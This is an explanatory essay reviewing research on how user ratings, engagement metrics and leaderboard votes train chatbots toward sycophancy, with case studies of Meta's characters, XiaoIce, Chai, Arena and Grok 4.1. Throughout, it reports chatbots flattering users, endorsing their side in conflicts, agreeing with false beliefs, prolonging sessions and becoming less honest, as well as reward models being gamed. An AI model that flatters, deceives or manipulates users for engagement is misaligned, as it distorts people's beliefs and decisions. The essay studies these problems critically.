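Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time. The reward model scores every agreeing reply half a point higher than every correction. With β = 2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.7, so the model now agrees 40% of the time. With β = 4, it agrees 65% of the time. If the starting model had agreed only 0.1% of the time, even β = 4 would leave the figure below 1%, so training adds the most agreement where the starting model already gave both kinds of reply fairly often.

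The half-point gap has to come from the raters. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it means they choose the agreeing reply over the correction 62% of the time. Training can turn this fairly mild preference into a strong habit in the model.

Whether light training makes a model agree more depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer agreement, rather than on whether agreement wins a majority of votes. The log-odds for each pair are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing reply, and the average covers all pairs in which one reply agrees and the other corrects. Suppose ten agreeing replies are each compared with the same correction. Raters prefer nine of them 60% of the time, but the tenth is so bad that they prefer it only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of the votes overall, yet the average log-odds are about −0.1, so very light training would make the model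 agree a little less. Heavier training would soon eliminate the tenth reply, favour the other nine and make the model agree more.

Shapira and colleagues offer two reasons why raters might favour agreement. Agreement seems kinder, even to raters who don't share the user's belief, and some raters do share it. They conjecture, but haven't tested, that shared belief has the strongest effect when people rate replies to their own messages, as chatbot users do when they click a thumb.

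As a remedy, they derive a penalty to subtract from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. The penalty, half a point in the example, is just large enough to keep such agreement at the starting model's level. But this requires a reliable detector of inappropriate agreement, and training may reinforce replies that the detector wrongly passes, much as it reinforced the word "bye". The theory assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so it predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

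### Whether raters really prefer agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked for this preference in three datasets of human choices between replies. The choices came from crowdworkers for Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude (HH-RLHF), visitors to a public website (Chatbot Arena) and annotators in five countries (Community Alignment). An AI grader judged whether each user's claim was valid and rated each reply on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It agreed with human judgements about 92% of the time on whether a reply was inappropriately agreeable.

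The table shows how much more often the preferred reply was the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

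The overall preference for agreement is weak, and the most common result in all three datasets was a tie. Much of the preference also appears where the user is right and agreement is appropriate. This is good evidence against the idea that people always reward flattery. Still, a model trained on many valid claims could learn that agreement is generally rewarded, and then agree with users who are wrong.

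The exception is Chatbot Arena, where the preference for agreement was strongest when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Of the three datasets, it is probably the closest to feedback from a chatbot product, because members of the public judge the replies for themselves. The result fits the conjecture about people who rate replies to their own messages, but does not test it, because the datasets also differ in their questions, raters and instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these choices, so the size of the effect on a model's behaviour is unknown.

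Inappropriate agreement can come from the prompt as well as from ratings. In the same study, placing a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, with no further training.

### How people rate advice that takes their side

Unlike votes in a dataset, experiments can show what would have happened if the same person had received a different reply. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to chatbots that endorsed or condemned what they had done in a conflict. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a written scenario and read a single reply. In another, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat.

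In both experiments, participants rated the endorsing replies 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Those who chatted live with the endorsing version also became 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the imagined scenarios, these differences were 62% and 28%. A later version of the study, published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 participants and also concludes that endorsing replies make people less willing to make amends.

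The comparison is starker than most choices that developers face. In the live experiment, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. A tactful chatbot that sympathised and then asked how the other person might have felt could well have earned higher ratings than the disapproving one did. The experiments also recorded what people said they would do, not whether they came back or apologised. A 9% difference in rated quality is perhaps smaller than expected against such a harsh alternative, but it would be enough to shift a model that trains on millions of ratings.

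In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) ran AI classifiers over more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated. They were looking for exchanges that could lead users to form false beliefs, hand their moral judgements to the AI, or let it make personal decisions for them. Examples include Claude confirming that a user is the victim of a conspiracy, pronouncing a partner "toxic", and writing romantic messages for a user to send word for word. Conversations with moderate or severe signs of any of these three risks had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

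The pattern changed when there were signs that harm had already happened. Where users had acted on the chatbot's words or adopted its moral verdicts, ratings were well below average, and many of these users expressed regret. A recurring comment about messages the AI had drafted was "it wasn't me". Where users had adopted false beliefs, ratings stayed above average, presumably because they hadn't realised that the beliefs were false. Users usually click thumbs-up before the consequences appear, and they never notice some of those consequences.

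These data are limited because each rating applied to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs was also rare, appearing in fewer than one in a thousand conversations in a separate sample of ordinary Claude use.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a preference model of the kind Anthropic uses in training also favours disempowering replies, as users' ratings did. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such replies, generated 32 replies to each and used the model to pick the best. The model, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, did not much change the rate of disempowering ones. Broader training data thus seems to weaken the preference found in raw thumbs ratings, but not to reverse it.

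### The case for listening to users

Paid annotators have biases too. Han and colleagues point out that annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, and that their priorities may differ from those of the public. An annotator can judge whether a cake recipe looks sensible, but a user who bakes it knows whether the cake rose. People may also have good reasons to want a warm chatbot, and researchers who prefer a drier one have no special authority to decide for them.

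The helpfulness score that fell in the heart experiment was a prediction of annotators' preferences, the same measure that Han and colleagues question. Part of the drop could therefore reflect a difference in taste between annotators and users, but that can't explain a chatbot saying goodbye when someone says hello. Han and colleagues suggest counting predicted hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness, which would let users influence the chatbot's tone without rewarding useless answers.

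Replacing users with AI judges doesn't remove the risk of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 admirable-sounding values that seemed likely to encourage it, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had an AI model write a marking scheme for each. The scheme for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views". A small model trained on these schemes agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the schemes rewarded the opposite values. The difference is modest, and values picked at random produced effects in both directions.

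Researchers also disagree about what sycophancy research measures. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the common tests and found that none measured how people perceive the replies. Many tests check whether a model changes its answer when the user describes themselves or asks "Are you sure?", but a changed answer might instead reflect ordinary instability or reasonable personalisation. The paper recommends a plainer term, such as "agreeableness bias", unless researchers have measured perception.

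Cheng and colleagues found that AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, but Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* that such a gap may partly reflect different moral judgements. They therefore compared each model with itself. Seven models first assessed a stranger's account of a conflict, then replied to the same account as if the user had written it. Between 28% and 46% of the critical judgements disappeared when the model addressed the person concerned, and most models softened their judgements further if the user had recently been sad or lonely. This is strong evidence that models adjust their judgements to their audience, but it doesn't show that user ratings taught them to.

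Asking people how they perceive a reply would help separate welcome warmth from flattery they resent, but it can't settle whether the reply was sycophantic. In Cheng and colleagues' study, participants who had talked to the endorsing chatbot called it "objective" or "fair" about as often as those who had talked to the critical one. If people can't tell that a chatbot is flattering them, developers can't learn it from their ratings either.

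## Retention and time spent as the target

Ratings depend on users noticing how good a reply was and bothering to click. Return visits and message counts can be recorded for every user without either step, so they appeal to companies that make chatbots for companionship or entertainment. But developers can't train on them directly, because no formula connects them to the model's weights.

Developers get around this by working in a loop. They collect conversations, train a reward model to predict something that correlates with engagement, and train the chatbot to score well on that model. Then they run an A/B test that measures engagement itself. If the new version does better, they release it and use its conversations as data for the next round.

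### From turns per session to return visits

Microsoft launched its companion chatbot XiaoIce in China in May 2014, long before today's large language models. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) explains that Microsoft judged it by *conversation-turns per session*, the average number of exchanges in a session. The first generation averaged 5. The fourth, released in August 2016, averaged 23, and the figure stayed there for two more generations while the number of active users grew from 150 million to 660 million. Each generation also added features, such as voice and image recognition, so the longer conversations can't be attributed to XiaoIce's manner alone.

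Microsoft used data to choose XiaoIce's personality. It analysed the conversations of millions of people, labelled as "desired" the users who didn't swear, bully or make inappropriate requests, and found that most of these users were young women. It then gave XiaoIce the persona of an affectionate 18-year-old girl.

Zhou and colleagues knew that their metric could mislead. A chatbot that keeps answering "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can lengthen a conversation by making the user explain, while one that books a concert ticket efficiently shortens it. They therefore averaged the metric over one to six months, reasoning that few people return to a chatbot that bores them. Averaging helps with tricks that bore users, but not with ones they enjoy. In a conversation that the paper presents as an example of empathy, a user who is exhausted from waiting for a late train says good night.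 XiaoIce replies "But I am not sleepy yet", and the two go on for about thirty more exchanges. One conversation can't show that the metric caused this, but Meta's heart-trained chatbots had the opposite fault of saying goodbye too soon.

Chai Research runs an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company had a chatbot fine-tuned on novels write four replies to each message, and a much smaller reward model pick the one to send. The training labels came free from users' behaviour, namely whether they kept talking and whether they pressed the button to request a different reply. With 24 million labelled replies, the method lengthened conversations by about 50%.

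The paper's abstract gives larger figures, a rise of up to 70% in conversation length that "translates to" more than 30% higher retention. In the detailed results, the longest conversations are only 54% longer than the baseline, and part of that gain came from switching to a better chat model. The retention figure comes from a separate 30-day test that compared three reward models with no reward model, with at least 10,000 new users per group.

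| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The first reward model produced the longest conversations and the smallest gain in retention. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the gap between the first two rows is probably real, but the gap between the last two may not be. Longer conversations therefore don't necessarily lead to more return visits, and a company that used length as a stand-in for retention would have picked the wrong model. The retention gains also grew over the month, so a next-day test would have understated them.

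Irvine and colleagues don't report how the chatbots' manner changed, but *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) does for chatbots trained on similar signals. Signals based on conversation length tended to increase controversial and unfriendly messages, presumably because people who have been provoked answer back. Signals based on users' reactions or the sentiment of their replies reduced such messages. The effect of optimising for engagement therefore depends on which measure a company uses, although people often assume that it favours warmth.

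### How Meta's loop works

Nie and colleagues give the fullest public account of such a loop in *CharacterFlywheel*, their March 2026 paper on Meta's AI characters. Meta made 15 versions in about a year, starting from its general-purpose model Llama 3.1. It tested the first seven mainly in-house, then launched the product on 29 July 2024 and tested the other eight on the public.

Each round began with real conversations. Meta filtered them for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates, and capped any one character at 3% of the sample so that a few popular characters wouldn't dominate. Trained annotators then chose the more engaging reply in each pair, and Meta trained a reward model on their choices. The training signal for engagement therefore came mostly from annotators' opinions of what is engaging. Predictions of users' own behaviour played a smaller part because thumbs data is biased.

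Meta first generated several replies to each user message, kept the one the reward model scored highest if its score passed a threshold, and fine-tuned the chatbot on the replies it kept. It then used reinforcement learning to raise the scores further.

Meta had to repeat this process because reward models go out of date. One trained on data up to 23 September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of the comparisons in that batch but only 57.2% of those in the October batch, where guessing would give 50%. Retraining with the October data raised the figure to 72.1%. Conversations change as the product and its users change, so a reward model used as a stand-in for engagement is reliable only on conversations similar to those it was trained on.

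The live test lasted seven days, typically with 10% of traffic on the new version and another 10% on the current one. Meta reported two metrics:

- *Engagement breadth* is the share of days on which a user was active, averaged over everyone in the group.
- *Engagement depth* is the total activity per user over the week, such as messages sent, averaged only over those who did anything at all.

Suppose a group has four users. In one week, the first is active on all seven days and sends 70 messages, the second is active on two days and sends 10, the third is active on one day and sends 4, and the fourth is never active. Breadth, the average share of days on which users are active, is (7/7 + 2/7 + 1/7 + 0)/4, or about 36%. Depth, the average number of messages per active user, is 84/3, or 28. Breadth is closer to retention and depth is closer to time spent, although depth can also rise because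 light users leave.

### Seven successes out of eight

The table shows the lift of each public version over the one before, with approximate 95% margins. The last two columns show how often each of two reward models scored the new version's replies higher than the old version's. Meta trained one reward model on conversations with the public and the other on conversations with its staff and contractors.

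| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, public | Win rate, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 | 68.1% | 57.3% |
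| 15 | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Six of the eight versions improved both engagement metrics, breadth and depth, and in four of those (10, 11, 13 and 14) both gains were clearly above zero. Breadth slipped in version 8 and depth fell in version 12. Nie and colleagues say that seven of the eight versions improved engagement, which is true of each metric separately but not of both together.

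That is still a high success rate. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that only about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve. Meta's rate was probably higher partly because each version bundled many changes, some of which had already won their own tests.

Multiplying the lifts together gives a rise of about 21% in breadth and about 74% in depth over the eight versions. This method tends to exaggerate the totals, but the gap between them is large. Most of the measured gain came from active users doing more, rather than from people turning up on more days.

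Some of the gain had little to do with personality. Version 9 introduced pictures on request, which Meta estimated raised breadth by 1.7%, all of that version's gain. In version 10 the chatbot began sending pictures unprompted, which Nie and colleagues call the main reason for the 2.1% gain. Sending unrequested pictures is arguably part of a chatbot's manner, though it is different from warmth or flattery.

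### Why version 12 failed

Version 12 scored highest on the reward model trained on public conversations, yet its depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A reward model learns from a limited sample of replies, so its scores for replies unlike that sample are little better than guesses, and some are far too high. Reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to produce whatever scores well, so if it runs for too long or optimizes too aggressively, the chatbot learns to give replies that the reward model overrates.

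Meta had a warning before the live test. Under the reward model trained on internal conversations, version 12's replies beat the previous version's only 43.7% of the time. The team now treats a wide gap between the two reward models as a danger sign. It also decided that the win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%.

Meta's own results support the warning about gaps better than they support the ceiling. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 kept within the 65% limit, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% and the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11 also exceeded the limit and did very well, so two of the three versions above 65% were among the best. The third, version 12, was the failure. The gap between the two reward models distinguishes version 12 much more clearly, at 27 points compared with 11 for version 14, the next largest. But one failure isn't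 enough to establish how wide a gap is too wide.

### Which traits moved, and why

Nie and colleagues report that the share of replies with positive sentiment rose by 33% and the share with a preachy tone fell by 31%. The timing doesn't fit well with the explanation that users rewarded a more positive, less preachy chatbot.

Preachiness fell from 26.9% to 18.6% of replies between versions 3 and 6, before the public launch. Sentiment rose from 47.3% in version 1 to 63.0% in version 8, and more than half of that rise also came before the launch, when Meta had run only small live tests of three versions. The largest jump, from 55.6% to 63.0%, came with version 8, which had no detectable effect on either engagement metric. The results by version include no sentiment figures after version 8, so they can't show whether the most successful versions were more cheerful.

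The paper's emoji figures are inconsistent. According to the text, emoji use changed by 238.5%, with spikes in versions 11 and 12. In the results table, the share of replies containing emoji starts at 27.8%, falls to 10.3% in version 9, rises to 20.2% in version 10 and ends at 16.7% in version 12. These changes are large, but none is close to 238.5%. The share of replies containing lists did rise by 238.5%, from 3.9% to 13.2%, so the text probably gives the list figure for emoji by mistake. Version 12 may have used more emoji per reply, which the table doesn't measure, but there is little evidence that emoji caused its failure.

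Several other influences shaped the chatbot's manner. Annotators followed guidelines that Meta wrote and revised, and they flagged needless refusals and stock phrases in every round. Engineers discarded pairs of replies that differed too much in length or number of emoji, so that the reward model wouldn't treat those as signs of quality. In one experiment the team removed every emoji from the text that the reward model scored, so it couldn't reward them. The average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the chatbot imitating the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

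To attribute a trait to selection, one would want a live test of two variants that differ only in that trait. Nie and colleagues report no such test for warmth or preachiness. Engagement very likely had some influence, because annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were and the company kept what won, but how much is unknown.

The chatbot also got better at staying in character. People who create a character on Meta's platforms write instructions for it, such as a temperament or a way of speaking. In chats where testers mildly challenged the chatbot, the share of replies that broke these instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. On a broader set of prompts, it fell less, from about 27% to 16%. Engagement and obedience to instructions needn't conflict, and Nie and colleagues take these results as evidence of that. But Meta was training for both, since annotators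 had marked the violations and rewritten bad replies.

Version 7 scored below the original Llama model on all eight benchmarks of general ability compared in the paper. The loss was small in general knowledge (79.5% against 83.6% on MMLU) and large in competition mathematics (50.5% against 68.0% on MATH) and basic programming (66.6% against 86.0% on MBPP). By version 14, general knowledge had recovered to 84.5% and mathematics had partly recovered, to 58.7%, but programming had dropped further, to 55.8%.

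Any narrow training can have this effect, so engagement isn't necessarily to blame. But the case shows how a live test can miss a loss of ability. Few people ask a fictional character to debug their code, so a version that has become worse at it will lose hardly any users. Selecting for engagement protects only the abilities that a product's users rely on. Meta noticed the decline because it ran the benchmarks separately.

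### What a return visit shows

Whether this kind of optimisation is good for users depends on what engagement measures. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) takes a generous view, in which long conversations "demonstrate the value of XiaoIce to users in their daily lives". Its examples include a single session of 7,151 turns over 29 and a half hours, or about one turn every 15 seconds. A session that long seems more a reason to worry about the user than evidence of satisfaction. Microsoft seems to have had doubts too. Zhou and colleagues report that the company ended sessions after 30 minutes to make users take a break for their health.

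OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) distinguishes time spent in the product from return visits. The company says less time is often a sign that the product worked, because the user got what they came for and left. But it does pay attention to whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, because it thinks this shows ChatGPT is useful enough to return to.

A bug in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, strongly supports the first half of that claim. Kohavi and colleagues report that it caused an experiment to show people very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, so a team that judged the experiment by these numbers would have released the bug. The numbers rose because people had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results were so bad.

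To find a better metric, Kohavi and colleagues split the monthly number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

The number of users can't serve as a metric in an A/B test, because the company decides how many people go into each group. A good search engine should reduce queries per session, provided that people are finding their answers and not giving up. That leaves sessions per user, which Kohavi and colleagues recommend increasing, because satisfied users come back more often. The Bing case is therefore evidence against rewarding the volume of use but not against rewarding return visits, on which Kohavi and colleagues agree with OpenAI.

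Their reasoning is sound for a search engine but weaker for a chatbot. Kohavi and colleagues wanted to count tasks per user, but settled for sessions because they had no good way to identify tasks. This substitution does little harm in web search, since most searches are over within minutes. But a conversation with a chatbot about a break-up may continue for five evenings, so a single task would count as five sessions. A chatbot that helped the person reach a decision on the first evening would score worse on sessions per user than one that soothed them every night without helping them decide.

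The argument also depends on people noticing when they are badly served and going elsewhere. Someone dissatisfied with Bing can try another search engine in seconds, but a companion with months of shared history is harder to replace. People also don't always notice when they are badly served. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants were more inclined to return to a chatbot that took their side, although it left them less willing to repair their relationships. Satisfaction predicted returning, as Kohavi and colleagues assume, but flattery also produces satisfaction.

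Slingshot, which makes the mental-health chatbot Ash, has the most developed defence of retention. Zhu and colleagues explain that clinical measures such as the PHQ-9, a nine-question survey of depression symptoms, are hard to collect at scale because many users never complete them, whereas the software logs return visits automatically. Ash users who engaged more also improved more on the PHQ-9. A chatbot can't help people who have stopped using it, so Zhu and colleagues consider it reasonable to work on retention first.

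The last point is fair, particularly for a young product that most people abandon quickly. The link with the PHQ-9 is weaker support than it looks, because people who already feel better may be more willing to keep going, so improvement could be causing the engagement. Even if engagement does help users of one version, a new version might raise retention in a way that has nothing to do with recovery. Next-day retention also counts as a loss someone who had one useful conversation, slept well and felt no need to return. Slingshot could test its assumption by sending the PHQ-9 to a random sample of each variant's users a month later. Many wouldn't answer, but a few hundred replies per variant would be some check on whether the versions that retain more users also help them.

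Retention is easier to justify as a target for entertainment, since nobody expects a novelist to prove that finishing the book leaves readers better off. If people return to Meta's AI characters because they enjoy them, the product is doing its job. But a return visit doesn't show whether the person is glad they spent an hour there or regrets it.

*Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Chai's researchers, acknowledges part of this problem when it says that retention "may not perfectly align with the metrics that are of true interest". Its alternative is the average time that users spend, which looks like a worse measure given the Bing case. The researchers tested a chatbot that picks one of three small models at random to write each reply, and it beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5 on both retention and time spent. They conclude that users found it more engaging,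 entertaining and useful. The data support "engaging" and perhaps "entertaining", but the researchers never measured usefulness.

Return visits and time spent are more informative together than apart. If people come back more often and need less time for each task, the chatbot has probably become more useful. If they spend more time and come back less, something has probably gone wrong. When both rise, as they did for Meta's most successful versions (11, 13 and 14), the result is ambiguous, because a better companion and a more habit-forming one would produce the same numbers. To tell the two apart, a company needs information that usage logs don't contain. For instance, it could ask a random sample of users a week later whether they were glad of the time they had spent, and refuse to release a version that raised engagement but lowered the share who said yes.

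## Public leaderboards and unannounced live trials

Return visits take days to measure, and usually only the company that runs the chatbot sees the results, whereas a vote between two answers takes seconds and can be collected publicly. Arena, a website first called Chatbot Arena and later LMArena, has collected such votes on models from dozens of developers since 2023. A visitor types a prompt, reads two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and picks one or declares a tie. A high place on the site's leaderboard is good publicity, so developers have a reason to build and release models that win there. Those may include models that flatter users, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Arena's voters tended to favor undeserved agreement.

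### From votes to ratings

If Arena ranked models by their share of votes, a model that happened to meet weak opponents would rank too high. It therefore gives each model a rating using the Bradley–Terry model, as Meta did for its helpfulness score. If model A's rating is d points higher than model B's, then, leaving ties aside:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model rated 10 points above another should win about 51% of the votes between them. With a 100-point lead it should win 64%, and with 200 points 76%. A program searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. These ratings can compare two models even if voters never saw them side by side. If model A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds of 1.5 in each pairing multiply to 2.25, so A should beat C 69% of the time.

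Like a retention figure, a rating doesn't show whether a model wins by making fewer mistakes or by complimenting people on their questions.

### Twenty-seven private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that Arena's ratings favoured companies that could test many anonymous variants and publish only the score of the one they preferred. The audit covers about 2 million votes on 243 models. To find hidden variants, the researchers crawled about 5,800 of the site's head-to-head comparisons between January and March 2025 and used the models' answers about their own identity. They counted 10 private variants from Google over the three months and 27 from Meta in March, just before it released its Llama 4 models. Another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for questions about images brought Meta's total to 43. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which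 competes on the leaderboard.

Choosing the best of 27 variants is strong selection. If votes correlate at 0.4 with flattery across variants, the formula for the best of N implies that the winner would on average be 0.8 standard deviations more flattering than a typical variant, ignoring noise in the votes.

Singh and colleagues were more concerned with inflated scores. They simulated a developer who tests several variants with ratings scattered around 1200 and publishes the highest. The paper gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary, but about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. The two figures can't both be right for the same simulation, since trying more variants never lowers the expected maximum. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points between variants and the second about 27. Arena replied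 that the researchers had picked the spread arbitrarily and that it determined the result. That is a fair criticism of the size of the effect, but publishing the highest of several scores inflates the expected result whenever the variants' ratings differ.

The researchers also ran a live test in which they submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling Arena that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap is due to chance, as Arena pointed out. But a developer who could publish only the higher score would still have gained four places. Two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That 38-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 34 points, so the difference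 is probably real but could be small.

Arena estimated that the luckiest of 50 variants gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, enough to win 51.6% of votes against an equally good model, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. It also denied favouring large companies, saying any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for and that it had helped Cohere test nine.

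New votes correct for luck in a score, but they don't change which variant was chosen. If the winner scored well because it was more flattering, it will keep scoring well and the public will keep using it. Arena's operators regard this kind of selection as a benefit. The Decoder quotes them as saying that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". In their first reply to the paper, they stressed that they publish only the score of the model a company releases. Willison found this reply disappointing, and it doesn't address the problem, because the company can look at the private scores before deciding which model to release.

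The site can also influence models through training, since developers receive conversations from the tests of their models. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with varying shares of Arena data. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts that resemble Arena's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena answered that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and that an AI judge, not people, picks the winners. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can learn to do well on this kind of test than that it would rise on the real leaderboard.

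### The Llama 4 that people voted for

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on the leaderboard, which ranked second. The score belonged to what Meta's launch text, quoted by Willison, called an "experimental chat version", a different model from the one people could download. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users soon noticed that the downloadable model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers of the version on the leaderboard.

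Meta told reporters that its Arena entry was a chat-optimised version and that it experiments with many variants. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena's rules did not explicitly forbid customised entries and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena replied that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 head-to-head results and added the downloadable version to the site. A user's post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put that version in 32nd place. It ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o.

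Arena offers *style control* to separate substance from presentation. It adds measurable differences between the two answers, such as length and formatting, to the Bradley–Terry calculation, which then estimates how much each one affects votes. Suppose a chatty model beats a plain one 60% of the time, a lead of 70 points. If the estimate across all votes is that its extra length and formatting would win 55% of the time between otherwise equal models, style accounts for 35 of those points, and the chatty model's adjusted lead is 35.

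With style control on, the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth, The Decoder reported, still far above the released version's 32nd. Ranks are a crude measure, but length and formatting seem to explain only part of the difference between the two Mavericks. The rest could come from better answers, or from enthusiasm and charm, which a count of words and headings doesn't measure. Style control can also overcorrect, because thorough answers tend to be longer and it may remove some credit the model deserved.

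Meta entered an experimental version of Maverick on the leaderboard but released a different one for download, so leaderboard votes did not determine the downloaded model's personality. The case is better evidence of what Meta expected voters to like. Meta deliberately built the experimental version for conversation, so its style was not the result of accidental drift.

### Grok 4.1's silent rollout

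xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, combined anonymous leaderboard entries with a trial on its own users. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) describes a "silent rollout" from 1 to 14 November 2025, in which the company sent a growing share of traffic on its website, its apps and the social network X to preliminary versions of the new model. Throughout the two weeks it ran blind comparisons on live traffic, and Grok 4.1 won 64.78% of them against the previous production model. On Arena's scale that would be a lead of about 106 points.

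Keeping the trial quiet reduces bias, because people who don't know that a model is new can't favour it for its novelty. But xAI did not say how many comparisons it ran, how it treated ties, which model it meant by "previous", or who did the choosing, though presumably users did. The result is unlikely to be luck, since even 1,000 comparisons would give a margin of error of only about 3 percentage points.

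On Arena, Grok 4.1 competed under the code names "quasarflux" and "tensor". The "quasarflux" version, which reasons before it answers, ranked first with 1483 points, 31 more than the best model from any other company. It should therefore beat that model about 54% of the time. VentureBeat noted that "quasarflux" held first place only briefly.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published the same day, has less flattering results. In the sycophancy test, the user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer, for example that the missing element in sodium bicarbonate is nitrogen, when it is hydrogen. The deception test, MASK, puts the model in a situation that rewards lying, asks for its view separately, and counts a lie if the two answers conflict. The table also includes the results in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), which covers a cheaper model released that September.

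| Model | Sycophancy rate | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 0.23 | 0.46 |

The new model's sycophancy rate was roughly triple Grok 4's, and its dishonesty rate was slightly higher. Whether dishonesty rose depends on the baseline, because many users may have been using Grok 4 Fast without reasoning, and the new model without reasoning was considerably more honest than that. Sycophancy rose relative to both older models.

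The comparison with Grok 4 is also imperfect. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports figures for the business version, tested with a system prompt that the company had found to reduce sycophancy. xAI tested Grok 4.1 with its own production prompt, so some of the increase may come from the change in prompt rather than the model.

### Whether the votes caused the sycophancy

The published figures don't establish that xAI released a more sycophantic Grok because users preferred it. The Decoder suggested that higher empathy may bring more sycophancy with it. Grok 4.1 did take the top places in a test of emotional intelligence, and its sample reply to someone grieving for a cat is longer and warmer than its predecessor's.

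The change could have come from training. xAI used reinforcement learning to optimise Grok 4.1's style and personality, with other AI models as judges. If those judges favoured agreeable replies, the model could have become sycophantic before any user compared it with another model. xAI writes that it also trained the model to be less sycophantic and that this worked, but it doesn't give the rate of sycophancy before that training.

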